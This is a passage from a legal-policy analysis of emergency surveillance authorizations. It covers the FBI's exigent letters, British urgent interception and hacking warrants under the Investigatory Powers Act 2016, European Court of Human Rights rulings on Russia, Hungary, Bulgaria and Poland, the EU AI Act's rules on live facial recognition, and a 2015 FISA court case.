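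That same month, investigators from the Inspector General's office questioned her about exigent letters. The next day, an agent in the unit asked Companies B and C for lists of every number for which they still lacked legal process. He attached Company B's list of 192 numbers to a single national security letter, and a senior counterterrorism official signed it. Other officials signed one for 35 numbers at Company C in July and one for 700 at Company A in September. The FBI called these "blanket" letters. It issued eight more, connected to two large operations and covering over 1,500 numbers, bringing the total to eleven by the end of October.

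The Inspector General rejected them all, mainly because the Electronic Communications Privacy Act does not provide for retroactive legal process. A national security letter requires a company to hand over records it must otherwise protect. If the company has already handed them over without a lawful basis, a later demand cannot make that disclosure lawful.

The blanket letters had other defects. None stated that the FBI already had the records, which it had held in some cases for more than three years. They lacked the memorandum that FBI policy required to explain why each number was relevant to an investigation. Company B's list included 39 numbers from domestic terrorism cases and five from criminal cases, although the FBI may use national security letters only for international terrorism and espionage. Most of the letters also omitted a certification that the law requires when the FBI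 orders a company to keep a request secret.

Even without these defects, the blanket letters would not have been retrospective approval, because the FBI was certifying its own earlier requests. The official who signed the first blanket letter did not remember it and said he normally relied on the accompanying memorandum, but this letter had none. He also had a strong reason to sign, since refusing would have left the FBI holding records without even the appearance of authority.

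A faster procedure would have helped, but it would still have left the decision to the agency that wanted the records. If the FBI had issued a proper national security letter two days after every exigent letter, the companies would have had better files, and supervisors might have caught some bad requests.

### Voluntary disclosure in an emergency

The FBI later argued that the exigent letters could be lawful under 18 U.S.C. 2702, the rule on voluntary disclosure. Until March 2006, a company could use this rule if it reasonably believed that an emergency involving immediate danger of death or serious physical injury justified disclosure. Congress then dropped the word "immediate" and changed the test to a good-faith belief that the emergency required disclosure without delay. Under both versions, the company decides whether to disclose, and no judge has to confirm the emergency before or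 after.

The bureau's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, told investigators that exigent letters used in true emergencies were defensible under this rule. The argument has some force for a kidnapping or a bomb threat, where a company could have lawfully released the records if it had known the facts. The Inspector General still rejected it as a defence of the practice, because the FBI had also used the letters without an emergency. Senior officials in the unit and FBI lawyers also said they had not relied on the rule at the time.

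The companies also rarely knew enough to form the belief the rule requires. Company B's employee learned the details of a case less than a quarter of the time. An analyst from Company A said "it wasn't my place to police the police". All three companies were working for the FBI under contract.

The emergency rule would have been fast enough for real threats to life. Rogers had used it in other cases, with a different form of letter. In August 2005 the FBI's lawyers issued guidance on the rule, requiring approval from a senior field-office manager or someone higher. They also explained that no subpoena should follow, because the disclosure was voluntary. They did not connect this guidance with the exigent letters, which the unit kept issuing for another 15 months.

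Company B added its own check on October 10, 2006. From then on, its employee stamped each exigent letter with a statement that someone was in danger of death or serious injury, and he released no records until the FBI requester had initialled it. He stamped the last 13 letters he received. The stamp made a named person responsible for claiming an emergency, which the unit had never done, but it gave the company no way to test the claim.

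The main weakness of voluntary disclosure as an emergency procedure is that the company has to rely on what the FBI tells it and may be the only outsider who ever learns of the request. A company that doubts an agent must also consider that someone might die if it refuses.

### What changed after 2007

The unit issued far fewer exigent letters after people inside the FBI learned of the Inspector General's investigation in May 2006, and the last one investigators found dates from that November. In March 2007, when the first report appeared, the FBI's deputy director banned letters that promised legal process later. The same day, the FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) defended national security letters as an indispensable tool. The bureau issued new guidance and trained its staff, and by early 2008 it had moved the companies' employees out of its offices.

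The FBI also reviewed the records it had collected and deleted those for nearly 20 percent of the numbers listed in exigent letters or blanket letters. It deleted records when it could not tie the request to a national security investigation open either at the time of the request or at the time of the review years later. It could therefore keep records it had obtained without lawful authority if they were relevant to a case. FISA's use bar is stricter, because relevance to a case does not lift it. Fine considered the review reasonable given the disorder the bureau had created.

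The reporters' records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until the Inspector General's investigators discovered how the bureau had obtained them. The investigators also examined 37 applications to the FISA Court connected with phone numbers from exigent letters and informal requests. In four sworn declarations, FBI agents had wrongly said that information came from national security letters. The Justice Department judged the errors immaterial to the applications but reported them to the court.

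FBI staff gave several reasons for signing letters they knew were inaccurate. Some thought a lawyer had approved the wording, and others said they had inherited the practice or that the companies accepted it. One agent said he feared something would blow up in the United States if he did not respond aggressively. Fine accepted that the bureau faced hundreds of threats a year while reorganizing its counterterrorism work, but he did not consider this an excuse.

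Caproni (2010) testified in *FBI's use of Exigent Letters* that the letters were the practice of one headquarters unit. About nine in ten of the letters that investigators found did come from that unit. But Fine held every level of the FBI partly responsible, from its most senior officials to the agents who signed the letters.

The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section decided not to prosecute anyone. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI consider disciplining the people involved, and in April 2010 the bureau was still considering it.

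After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that it could have obtained certain records without legal process or an emergency if the company gave them voluntarily. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, agreed, on grounds that remain classified. The FBI said it did not currently intend to use the full extent of this authority and would brief Congress before changing its policy. Fine urged Congress to examine the opinion because the authority lacked the oversight rules that Congress had attached to national security letters.

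## How Britain put judges behind urgent warrants, 1985 to 2018

Until 2018, British judges took no part in approving interception warrants, urgent or not. A Secretary of State, one of the government's senior ministers, decided each case. The FBI's exigent letters lacked even that check, because the agents who wanted the records signed the letters themselves. But the British urgent procedure only covered cases in which the minister was not available to sign, and it did not provide for any independent decision afterwards.

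Under the UK's *Interception of Communications Act 1985*, a senior official could sign an urgent warrant if the minister had expressly authorized it, usually by telephone, and the warrant recorded the authorization. An ordinary warrant lasted two months, but one signed by an official lapsed at the end of the second working day after the day of issue unless the minister signed a renewal.

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 kept the procedure but let an urgent warrant last five working days. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), a retired judge who inspected interception after the event, described such warrants as exceptional. If the minister renewed one, it continued for three months in a serious crime case and six months in a national security case, according to the official code that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Big Brother Watch and Others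 v. the United Kingdom*.

The five-day limit on these warrants guarded against an official who misunderstood the minister or claimed a permission the minister had never given. It also made the minister reconsider a decision made in a hurry. But the same person made both decisions, and the second wasn't needed if the agency finished within the five days.

### The double lock

Three reviews of surveillance law published in 2015 made 198 recommendations between them. David Anderson, the government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote one, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wrote another. A panel convened by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think-tank, wrote the third, called the Independent Surveillance Review.

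Anderson proposed a new commission to provide judicial authorization for all interception warrants, according to the UK Parliament's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*. The Bingham Centre (2015), a research institute on the rule of law, had urged him to recommend judicial authorization the year before. Anderson kept a role for ministers in foreign policy and defence cases, but saw little need for one in police cases. Police cases made up about 70 percent of the 2,300 warrants the Home Secretary authorized each year.

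The Independent Surveillance Review also proposed dividing warrants by purpose. A judge alone would authorize warrants against serious and organized crime. For national security, a minister would authorize the warrant and a judge would review it before it took effect. In an urgent case, the minister could put the warrant into effect immediately but would have to notify the judge straight away, and the judge would then have fourteen days to review it. The fourteen days are hard to explain, because the panel also wanted judges to be available at all times of the year.

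In November 2015 the government published a draft bill that required both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner to approve every interception warrant. Three parliamentary committees examined the draft, and the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill took the most evidence on who should authorize warrants.

Lord Carlile, a former reviewer of terrorism law, and Owen Paterson, a former minister, wanted ministers alone to decide, because ministers answer to Parliament and voters for their mistakes. The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that no minister had ever explained a warrant to Parliament. This is a strong reply, since Parliament can't question a minister about a warrant it doesn't know exists. Several other groups wanted judges alone to decide. Sir Bruce Robertson, who approved security warrants jointly with ministers in New Zealand, said the arrangement had worked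 during his three years in office and his predecessor's nearly fourteen. The committee accepted the double lock, which required both a minister and a judge to approve a warrant.

Witnesses to the committee were more divided on how closely a commissioner would examine the minister's decision. The draft required commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review. Article 19, a free-expression group, feared commissioners would overturn a warrant only if no reasonable minister could have issued it. Matthew Ryder, a barrister, said a commissioner would be essentially bound by the minister's view of the facts. But Lord Judge and Sir Stanley Burnton, two retired judges who then oversaw surveillance and interception, thought the old "no reasonable minister" test no longer applied to such cases. Tom Hickman, another barrister, explained that in human rights cases the courts decide for themselves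 whether a measure is necessary and proportionate.

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, said that commissioners would check whether the original decision was flawed, not make the decision again. The Joint Committee was satisfied with this, but *Investigatory Powers Bill 2016* (2016), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, called for a full review of the merits. It also called for lawyers with security clearance to argue for the person under surveillance, who would otherwise be unrepresented. The Home Office offered commissioners a budget to consult outside lawyers when they thought it necessary.

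Parliament kept the judicial review principles in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, but also required commissioners to take enough care to meet the act's general duties on privacy. In April 2018, before the new warrants began, IPCO (2018) published a notice on how commissioners would approach their decisions. Computer Weekly reported that the notice went further than many commentators had expected in letting commissioners challenge a minister on necessity and proportionality. This answers part of Article 19's objection, but the notice does not bind commissioners, so the depth of the review still depends on which judge receives the case.

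### The dispute over five working days

The double lock made the urgent procedure much more important. The procedure had previously waived only the minister's signature, but now it would also let the state act without the judge's approval, the main safeguard in the new law.

According to the Joint Committee, the draft bill gave the commissioner five working days to review an urgent warrant, and the warrant lapsed unless the commissioner approved it by then. The Home Office later said instead that its draft had provided for a commissioner to review the renewal of an urgent warrant but not the decision to issue it. If so, an agency that finished within five working days would never have had to justify the warrant to a judge.

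Several witnesses called the five days excessive. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, warned that agencies could use the powers and do the damage long before the deadline. Amnesty International thought the provision could easily become a loophole. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, pointed out that High Court judges often hear and grant urgent applications. It argued that if the government appointed enough commissioners, they would be at least as easy to reach as a minister, and few warrants would need the urgent procedure.

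The Joint Committee accepted that some warrants could not wait, but it saw no clear reason for a review period as long as five working days and suggested 24 hours from the minister's signature instead. Two academics writing on the UK Human Rights Blog in February 2016 welcomed the recommendation and also found little justification for the longer period.

The government responded in March in the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016). The revised bill cut the period to three working days, for hacking as well as interception, and made clear that the commissioner had to review the original decision. The Home Office believed that three working days would give officials time to present the facts and the commissioner time to decide, and said the change would not delay operations when an agency needed a warrant urgently.

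Neither statement explains why 24 hours would have been too short. An urgent warrant is already in force when the review period starts, so a shorter period would not delay the operation. The minister must have heard enough facts to judge the warrant necessary and proportionate before authorizing it, and officials could send the commissioner the same facts.

A better defence of the longer period is that the officials who know the case are busiest on the first day. With a shorter deadline, officials handling a kidnapping may have to write the application to the judge while they are still listening to calls and directing officers. A rushed application could also leave out facts that count against the warrant. Congress accepted a similar argument about staff time when it lengthened the American emergency deadline in 2001. But this is a reason to allow a day or two for preparing papers in some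 cases, not to exclude weekends and holidays from the deadline.

### A warrant issued before Easter

Only working days count towards the review deadline, so a warrant issued on a Monday needs a decision by the end of Thursday, but one issued on a Friday doesn't need a decision until the end of the following Wednesday.

Public holidays extend this further. Suppose a minister authorized an urgent interception at six in the evening on Thursday, April 18, 2019, the day before Good Friday. Good Friday and Easter Monday were public holidays, so the next working day was Tuesday, and the commissioner would have had until the end of Thursday, April 25, a week after the warrant was issued.

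The time limits proposed or considered in 2015 and 2016 would have produced very different results for the same warrant. The table also includes the 48 hours that the 1968 American law gave officials to apply to a judge.

| Limit | Latest time for the review |
|---|---|
| 24 hours, as the Joint Committee suggested | Friday, April 19, 6 p.m. |
| 48 hours | Saturday, April 20, 6 p.m. |
| Three working days, as in the act | End of Thursday, April 25 |
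| Five working days, as in the draft bill | End of Monday, April 29 |
| Fourteen days, as the Independent Surveillance Review proposed | Thursday, May 2 |

Cutting the commissioner's deadline from five working days to three brought it forward by four calendar days over this Easter, but it was still six days later than under the 24-hour proposal. Interception continues over the holiday, so if the target spent the weekend arranging a drug shipment, the agency could record every call and act on what it heard before any judge had to review the case.

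Under either of the shorter limits, a commissioner would have had to work over the holiday. That would take money and judges' time, but the procedure already relies on officials and a minister being able to deal with an emergency on any day. The commissioner may decide sooner than the act requires. The statutory limit matters most when the agency sends weak papers or sends them late, because it sets how long an unjustified interception can lawfully continue before the commissioner decides.

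### From notice to refusal

The rules for urgent interception warrants took effect on June 27, 2018. That December, IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018) announced that the double lock covered all warrants for investigatory powers.

A Secretary of State or, for serious crime in Scotland, a Scottish minister decides whether to issue the warrant. As before, an official may sign for an absent minister. The minister must find the warrant necessary and proportionate, as in an ordinary case, and must also judge that there is an urgent need to issue it.

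Once the minister has told a judicial commissioner about the warrant, the commissioner must review it and reply before the deadline. The test is as strict as it would be if the operation had not already begun. The commissioner may not approve a warrant that lacked proper grounds just because it produced useful intelligence, at least if the question is whether the minister's decision was sound when made.

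*Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* specifies what happens if the commissioner refuses approval, but not if the commissioner misses the deadline. According to the Joint Committee, the warrant would have lapsed in that case under the draft bill. Under the act, an urgent warrant without a decision seems to remain in force until its ordinary expiry after five working days. In the Easter case, the interception could therefore continue from Thursday night to the end of the Monday after Easter Monday. A commissioner is unlikely to ignore a legal duty, but a single deadline for both approval and expiry would have prevented this.

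If the commissioner refuses to approve an urgent warrant, the warrant ends and the minister may not renew it. The commissioner must give written reasons. The minister cannot ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner for a second decision. This rule is sensible, because an appeal would raise the question of whether interception should continue in the meantime, and the state has already had days of surveillance without a judge's approval.

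After a refusal, the agency may still be able to apply for an ordinary warrant against the same person, perhaps with better evidence, since nothing in the act's sections on approval and refusal forbids it. A commissioner would have to approve that warrant before it took effect. If the commissioner refused, the minister could ask for a second decision, which the act does not allow for a refused urgent warrant.

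The Home Office told Parliament in 2016 that all activity must stop after a refusal. The act is less strict and requires the agency to stop only as far as is practicable. This allows for an interception that depends on a telephone company's equipment, which may take hours to disconnect, but the agency is the first to judge what is practicable.

The commissioner may also refuse the warrant without ordering the agency to destroy the material or limit its use. No automatic rule then restricts how the material is used, unlike under FISA. If the commissioner does make an order, the minister can ask the head of IPCO to review it, and the head of IPCO can confirm it or make a new one.

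Copying the American bar on using recordings at trial would achieve little for interception in Britain, since the Home Office describes warranted interception as a source of intelligence only. The agency would not have expected to use the recordings in court. An order to destroy them, or to stop using them to choose new targets, would take away something of value. But the order has to come before the agency has passed the information on, which may be difficult after a week.

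A judge's refusal to approve an urgent warrant does not make the earlier surveillance unlawful. This rule protects the officers who relied on a warrant that appeared valid and the telephone company that helped them. Without it, a company might refuse to act on any urgent warrant until a judge had approved it, which would defeat the purpose of the procedure.

This protection does not cover every flaw in an urgent interception. If a minister had acted for an improper purpose, for example, the person affected could still complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court for surveillance complaints. But that person will rarely know about the interception. The rules on refusal do not require anyone to tell the target, whereas FISA provides for notice to Americans when no order follows an emergency authorization. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can inform someone who has suffered from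 a serious error by a public authority, but a refused warrant does not automatically count as one.

### Urgent hacking

Sections 109 and 110 of the act apply nearly the same procedure to equipment interference, the legal name for hacking by the state. This includes accessing a computer remotely and secretly copying the data on a phone during a search. The main difference is who issues the warrant. A minister issues it for the intelligence agencies, while the chief of the force or agency concerned issues it for the police.

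An urgent police hacking warrant therefore begins with less outside control than an urgent interception warrant. No minister has to agree to it, and the commissioner is the first person outside the police to judge it. The Home Office recognized the same problem with later changes to police hacking warrants, and required a commissioner to review those changes because police chiefs could otherwise make them without independent consideration. An urgent warrant postpones that consideration, so the time allowed for review matters more for police hacking than for interception.

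The commissioner has three working days here too, although IPCO's annual report for 2017 still gave the draft bill's figure of five days. After a refusal, the agency has the same duty to stop, and the commissioner has the same power to order the destruction of material or limit its use. Under the act, a refusal again does not affect whether the agency's earlier actions were lawful.

Section 110 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* adds a power that interception does not need. The commissioner may authorize further hacking to help the agency stop what it has started. An order to stop is enough only when the agency can comply without further action, and police who have installed software that copies messages from a suspect's laptop may have to enter the laptop again to remove it. Without the extra permission, they would have to leave the software in place or break into the machine without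 a warrant.

Conditions on use also matter more for hacking, because police can use what they find as evidence in a prosecution. A commissioner who forbade this could deny them the evidence they wanted, much as the American use bar can.

Both sets of rules also cover targeted examination warrants, which let an agency look at the content of certain material it already holds from bulk collection. If a commissioner refuses to approve an urgent one, the commissioner may limit the use of what the agency selected but has no power under these sections to order its destruction. The agency did not obtain the material under the refused warrant, so the refusal affects only the permission to examine it.

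### Who checks the urgency

The Joint Committee had recommended a definition of "urgent" as well as a shorter time limit. Witnesses worried that officials could stretch the word to cover many situations. John Hayes, the security minister, had written that agencies treated a warrant as urgent only when they had an immediate and limited window of opportunity. On the UK Human Rights Blog, the two academics suggested that a definition could be based on an immediate threat to life.

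The government set out what counted as urgent in draft codes of practice rather than in the bill. The Home Office listed three categories: an imminent threat to life or of serious harm, a significant opportunity to gather intelligence, and a significant opportunity for an investigation, such as a drug shipment about to arrive. Under its description, an intelligence opportunity could qualify because it was rare or fleeting, or because the intelligence was important. But important intelligence is not always urgent. An agency that has wanted to hear a terrorist leader's calls for months has had plenty of time to ask a judge. The current code closes this gap by making urgency depend on whether officials could reasonably have obtained approval in the time available.

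A definition in a code helps only if somebody checks that officials have followed it. As the first section explained, the act lists necessity and proportionality as matters for the commissioner to review, but not urgency.

Commissioners can arguably go further, since the act does not expressly limit them to those questions. They must decide whether to approve "the decision to issue the warrant", and a minister can make that decision alone only in an urgent case. A court reviewing any other official's decision would normally ask whether the conditions for using the power existed. A commissioner could do the same, and refuse to approve a warrant if no sensible minister could have thought the case urgent.

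The wording of the act makes this argument difficult. It requires commissioners to apply judicial review principles to the two listed matters, but does not extend those principles to urgency. In the act of 2000, Parliament had already given commissioners the power to annul an authorization for police microphones and cameras in homes for lack of urgency. The absence of a similar power from the rules on interception suggests that Parliament did not intend commissioners to refuse a well-founded warrant solely for lack of urgency.

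JUSTICE had asked Parliament in March 2016 to amend the procedure so that ministers could not use it arbitrarily. The change to three working days did not meet that request, because a minister who falsely claims an emergency but has good evidence for the warrant can expect approval on the third day as easily as on the fifth. IPCO's inspectors examine how agencies use their powers and can later find a pattern of false emergencies, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can criticize an agency in a published report. That may discourage repeated abuse, but it comes too late to protect people whose calls the agency has already heard.

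## What European law has required of urgent surveillance since 2015

Britain's urgent warrants have to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights as well as British law. Since 2015 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the convention's member states, has examined the urgent procedures of several other countries. Its rulings bear on whether anyone independent checks that there was an emergency, which British interception law leaves unclear.

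Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights explained that surveillance must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as national security, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The law must set out whose communications the state may intercept, for which offences and for how long, and how officials must handle, share and destroy what they collect. Because people rarely learn that the state has intercepted their communications, the court can judge the law itself without proof of an actual interception. It looks for safeguards when officials order the surveillance, while they carry it out, and after it ends. The target can't object during the first two stages, so the court prefers a judge to supervise those stages, but it accepts another body that is sufficiently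 independent of the executive.

### Review of the emergency itself

The Russian urgent procedure described in the first section failed this test in 2015. The court objected that officials had unlimited discretion in security cases and that the judge had no power to review the emergency afterwards. It did not object to the 48 hours without a judge as such.

The Russian government cited an appeal judgment of December 2013 in its defence. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Russian Supreme Court had refused in that judgment to admit recordings from an urgent interception as evidence, because a judge had been told about the interception but had never ruled on whether it was lawful and necessary. A missing review could therefore lead a Russian court to exclude recordings, but this protected only people the state prosecuted. If the police recorded someone's calls for 47 hours and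 took no further action, that person had no trial at which to object, and Russian law did not require anyone to tell them about the recording.

The time limits were also hard to enforce. Telephone companies had to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to all mobile calls, and the rules prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions. In most cases officers did not have to show the company a judge's order. The court concluded that supervisors could not discover interceptions that lacked proper authorization. They also could not have discovered an urgent interception that ran past 48 hours, because only the agency knew when it had begun. Enforcing a time limit requires a record of the starting time that the agency cannot omit or change.

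### What the court said about emergencies in Hungary

In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (January 2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered a law that gave judges no part in anti-terrorism surveillance. A special police unit could secretly search homes, open post and monitor electronic communications if the Minister of Justice agreed. Each permission lasted up to 90 days. In cases of extreme urgency, the unit's director could authorize surveillance for up to 72 hours without the minister's agreement.

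The Hungarian government argued that a minister was better qualified than a judge to make these decisions, because they depended on foreign and domestic politics and the minister was politically responsible for them. The court thought this might be arguable from an operational standpoint, but was not convinced that a minister could properly assess whether surveillance was strictly necessary, both to protect democratic institutions in general and to obtain vital intelligence in the particular operation.

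The court accepted that in some emergencies a judge's prior approval would not be feasible, or would waste "precious time", but it considered the 72-hour power sufficient for any such case. This undercuts the common argument that emergencies require leaving judges out altogether. If a law already lets officials act alone for three days, the possibility of an emergency does not justify letting a minister approve 90 days of surveillance without a judge.

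The court required that measures taken under the 72-hour power "be subject to a post factum review". A European Court of Human Rights summary of the case calls this "post factum judicial review", but the word "judicial" does not appear in that sentence of the judgment. The difference matters to a country that wants to give the task to a specialist body instead of a court. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court called for external control that was "preferably judicial" and wrote that control by an independent body, normally a judge with special expertise, should be the rule. The best reading is that an independent body other than a court may carry out the review, but a minister may not.

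Hungary had no independent review of either kind. The minister reported to a parliamentary committee at least twice a year, but only about operations in general. The court found that Hungary had violated Article 8.

In the same judgment, the court also said that later review is not enough for some kinds of surveillance. It recalled a 2012 ruling about the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf*, in which it had required independent approval before the state put journalists under surveillance to find their sources. Once the state knows who a source is, no later decision can restore the source's confidentiality. The case for acting before approval is therefore weaker when surveillance does all its harm at the start.

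Hungary was slow to change its law. The Committee of Ministers, through which the governments of the Council of Europe supervise compliance with the court's judgments, heard in October 2022 that legislation was being prepared. In March 2023, almost seven years after the judgment became final, the committee expressed its "deepest concern", as Daily News Hungary reported in *Severe problems found in Hungary concerning secret surveillance* (2023).

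### A 24-hour procedure in Bulgaria

In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an urgent procedure that let three senior officials, two agency heads and an interior ministry official, order surveillance without a warrant. They could do so only if there was an immediate risk that someone would commit one of a list of serious offences, or a risk of an immediate threat to national security.

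The operation had to stop unless a judge issued a warrant within 24 hours. The judge also decided whether officials would keep or destroy what they had already collected. A warrant validated the earlier surveillance. The court took this to mean that the judge had to assess both whether officials had needed the urgent procedure and whether the surveillance should continue, which was the main difference from Russia.

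The court's assessment used yearly figures published by the National Bureau, Bulgaria's surveillance watchdog. The figures also cover a second, less important exception for urgent cases. After a judge issued a warrant, the head of the relevant agency normally had to give a further order before surveillance could begin. In urgent cases, officers could start without that order if they informed the head immediately.

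| Year | People under surveillance | People under surveillance without a prior warrant | Cases without the agency head's further order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4,202 | 125 | 742 |
| 2015 | 2,638 | 29 | 604 |
| 2016 | 2,749 | 49 | 685 |
| 2017 | 2,748 | 28 | 640 |
| 2018 | 3,046 | 7 | 607 |
| 2019 | 3,310 | 15 | 548 |
| 2020 | 3,042 | 4 | 435 |

Officers were evidently often in a hurry, since they skipped the agency head's order in 435 cases in 2020. But they started surveillance without a judge's approval against only four people, or 0.13 percent of everyone under surveillance that year. One likely reason is that judges answered quickly. Outside criminal proceedings already under way, a judge had to decide an ordinary application within 48 hours, or 24 hours if it concerned terrorism.

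Another, less reassuring explanation for the figures is that ordinary warrants were so easy to get that agencies had little reason to act without a judge. Judges granted 93.2 percent of applications in 2020. The Specialised Criminal Court issued about half of all warrants from 2018 onwards, and its appeal court had held that judges needed to check only the formal requirements. In two of its own judgments, the Specialised Criminal Court described about thirty warrants with wording so general that it could have fitted any application.

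The most serious allegations in the case concerned ordinary warrants. In July 2021 the interior minister told the Bulgarian parliament that he had documents showing surveillance of at least 123 anti-government protesters under warrants from the Specialised Criminal Court. The European court concluded that the ordinary procedure did not, in practice, ensure that surveillance was necessary and proportionate. This was one of several faults that led it to find a violation of Article 8.

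This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the court's approval of the urgent procedure, which relied on the same judges. If a court president signed ordinary warrants without studying the evidence, there was little reason to expect closer study of an urgent case with a 24-hour deadline. The court based its approval on the text of the law and the small number of times the procedure had been used. It cited no case in which a judge had rejected an official's claim of urgency or ordered recordings destroyed. The ruling is therefore good authority on how to write an urgent procedure, but weak evidence that Bulgaria's worked.

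The Committee of Ministers later ended its supervision of a 2007 judgment against Bulgaria, after what the Council of Europe called important steps, including stronger rules on judicial authorization. The Committee kept the 2022 judgment under supervision to deal with the remaining problems.

### Three months without a judge in Poland

A Polish law of 2016 allowed a much longer delay. Under the Anti-Terrorism Act, the head of the ABW, a security agency, could order secret surveillance of a foreigner suspected of terrorist activity for up to three months. The act did not limit this power to emergencies. The agency needed a judge's approval only to continue beyond three months, so no judge would have reviewed an operation that ended sooner.

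The Prosecutor General and a government minister supervised the head of the agency. The Prosecutor General could also order the agency to destroy irrelevant data, but at the time of the ruling the same person was also Minister of Justice. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation because no independent body authorized or reviewed the surveillance during those three months. The court also noted that the power reached well beyond foreigners, since the agency could listen to anyone in contact with a target.

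Poland's initial period was about thirty times as long as Hungary's 72 hours, but the court did not set a maximum in any of these four cases. It accepted 24 hours in Bulgaria, where the judge had full powers, and rejected 48 hours in Russia, where the judge's powers were limited. It was willing to accept 72 hours in Hungary if an independent review followed. The reviewer's powers mattered more than a difference of a day or two. A British urgent warrant can run for a week over Easter before a commissioner has to rule on it, and these judgments do not settle whether that is too long.

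### Telephone records and live facial recognition in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union, a separate court that interprets EU law, has developed its own rule for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). The police must normally get approval from a court or an independent administrative body before obtaining such data from a telephone company. In duly justified urgent cases, approval may come afterwards, but the review must take place "within a short time". The Court of Justice has not defined this in hours or days.

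The Court of Justice has been more precise about who may carry out the review. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian theft case, a public prosecutor had approved access to the data. The Court held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later argue the case in court is not independent enough, and that a later examination by the trial court could not make up for the missing review. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), which arose from an Irish murder case, it held that a police officer could not approve access either, even with help from a specialist police unit and the possibility of later judicial review.

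The European Court of Human Rights relied on the Irish judgment when it rejected Poland's rules on communications data. The court found Poland's form of retrospective judicial review insufficient. Telephone companies had to keep everyone's data for 12 months, and the police and intelligence services could consult it at any time without the companies' involvement. Reviewing each search afterwards could not make the unlawful collection of the data lawful.

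EU legislators wrote an exact deadline into the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The act generally forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, but it allows exceptions for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

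A member state must also pass a national law before its police can use these exceptions.

Under Article 5(3), the police need prior authorization from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a duly justified situation of urgency they may start without it, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours at most. Weekends and holidays count towards the 24 hours. If police searching for an abducted child switch on the system at a railway station at six in the evening on the Thursday before Easter, they must apply by six in the evening on Good Friday. They must apply even if they find the child after two hours and switch the system off, because they were allowed to start without authorization only on the condition that they request it.

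If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. This is stricter than the British interception rules, which let the commissioner decide whether the material is destroyed, and FISA's use bar, which only restricts how officials use the information.

The article gives the police 24 hours to request authorization but sets no deadline for the decision. It also does not require them to switch off the system if the decision is slow, as Bulgarian law did after 24 hours. National law can add such a rule, but without one, the cameras could keep running while the application is pending.

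The second gap is that the authority must be satisfied that the use is necessary, proportionate and strictly limited in time, place and the people it covers, but Article 5(3) does not list urgency among these points. Under the act's preamble, the police should explain why they could not apply earlier, so the authority will at least have their reasons. It could refuse authorization by arguing that a use without real urgency was never lawful, but the article would have been clearer if it included this rule.

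### The rules compared

The table lists the European rules alongside the British and American ones from earlier sections. The Russian, Hungarian, Bulgarian and Polish rows describe the law that the European Court of Human Rights examined.

| Regime | Review clock | Does the reviewer assess the urgency? | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, interception | Officials inform a judge within 24 hours and stop after 48 without an order | No | Interception stops, but the judge cannot order destruction |
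| Hungary, anti-terrorism surveillance | Director's authorization lasts up to 72 hours | No independent review | No independent body can refuse |
| Bulgaria, secret surveillance | Judge issues a warrant within 24 hours or the operation stops | Yes, as the European court read the law | Surveillance stops, and the judge decides whether officials keep or destroy the material |
| Poland, Anti-Terrorism Act | Judge decides only on an extension after three months | No, and the power does not require urgency | Surveillance cannot continue beyond three months |
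| EU, access to communications data | Independent review "within a short time" | Urgency must be duly justified | Depends largely on national law |
| EU, live facial recognition | Police apply within 24 hours, with no deadline for the decision | Not among the listed points, though police should explain it | Police stop immediately and delete everything |
| UK, interception | Commissioner decides within three working days after the day of issue | Not among the listed points | Agency stops as soon as practicable, and the commissioner may order destruction |
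| US, surveillance under FISA | Government applies within seven days | Not among the required findings | Surveillance stops and the use bar applies |

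## How American courts reviewed emergency surveillance, 2015 to 2026

The European rulings mostly reviewed the laws themselves, whereas American judges review individual emergency authorizations, almost always in secret. One released opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re a U.S. Person* (2015), describes such a review. The surveillance had already ended when the government asked for approval.

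### The application of June 2015

On Thursday, June 11, 2015, the Assistant Attorney General for National Security authorized the FBI to use a pen register or trap-and-trace device in a counterterrorism investigation of a "U.S. person". These devices record the numbers of outgoing and incoming calls, but not the conversations. The Assistant Attorney General could give this authorization because FISA's definition of "Attorney General" included that position.

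The FBI used the device briefly, collected a small amount of information, then stopped and did not ask to resume. The government still had to apply to the court, because FISA's emergency clause for these devices has its own restriction on using the information. Unless the court approves within seven days of the authorization, the government generally may not use what it collected or anything derived from it.

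The seven days therefore limit the judge as well as the government. The opinion gives the exact times.

| Event | Time | Time left for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Official authorizes the device | June 11, 6:44 p.m. | 7 days |
| Government submits a draft application | June 16, 4:54 p.m. | Just under 50 hours |
| Government files the final application | June 18, 10:59 a.m. | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Period for approval ends | June 18, 6:44 p.m. | None |

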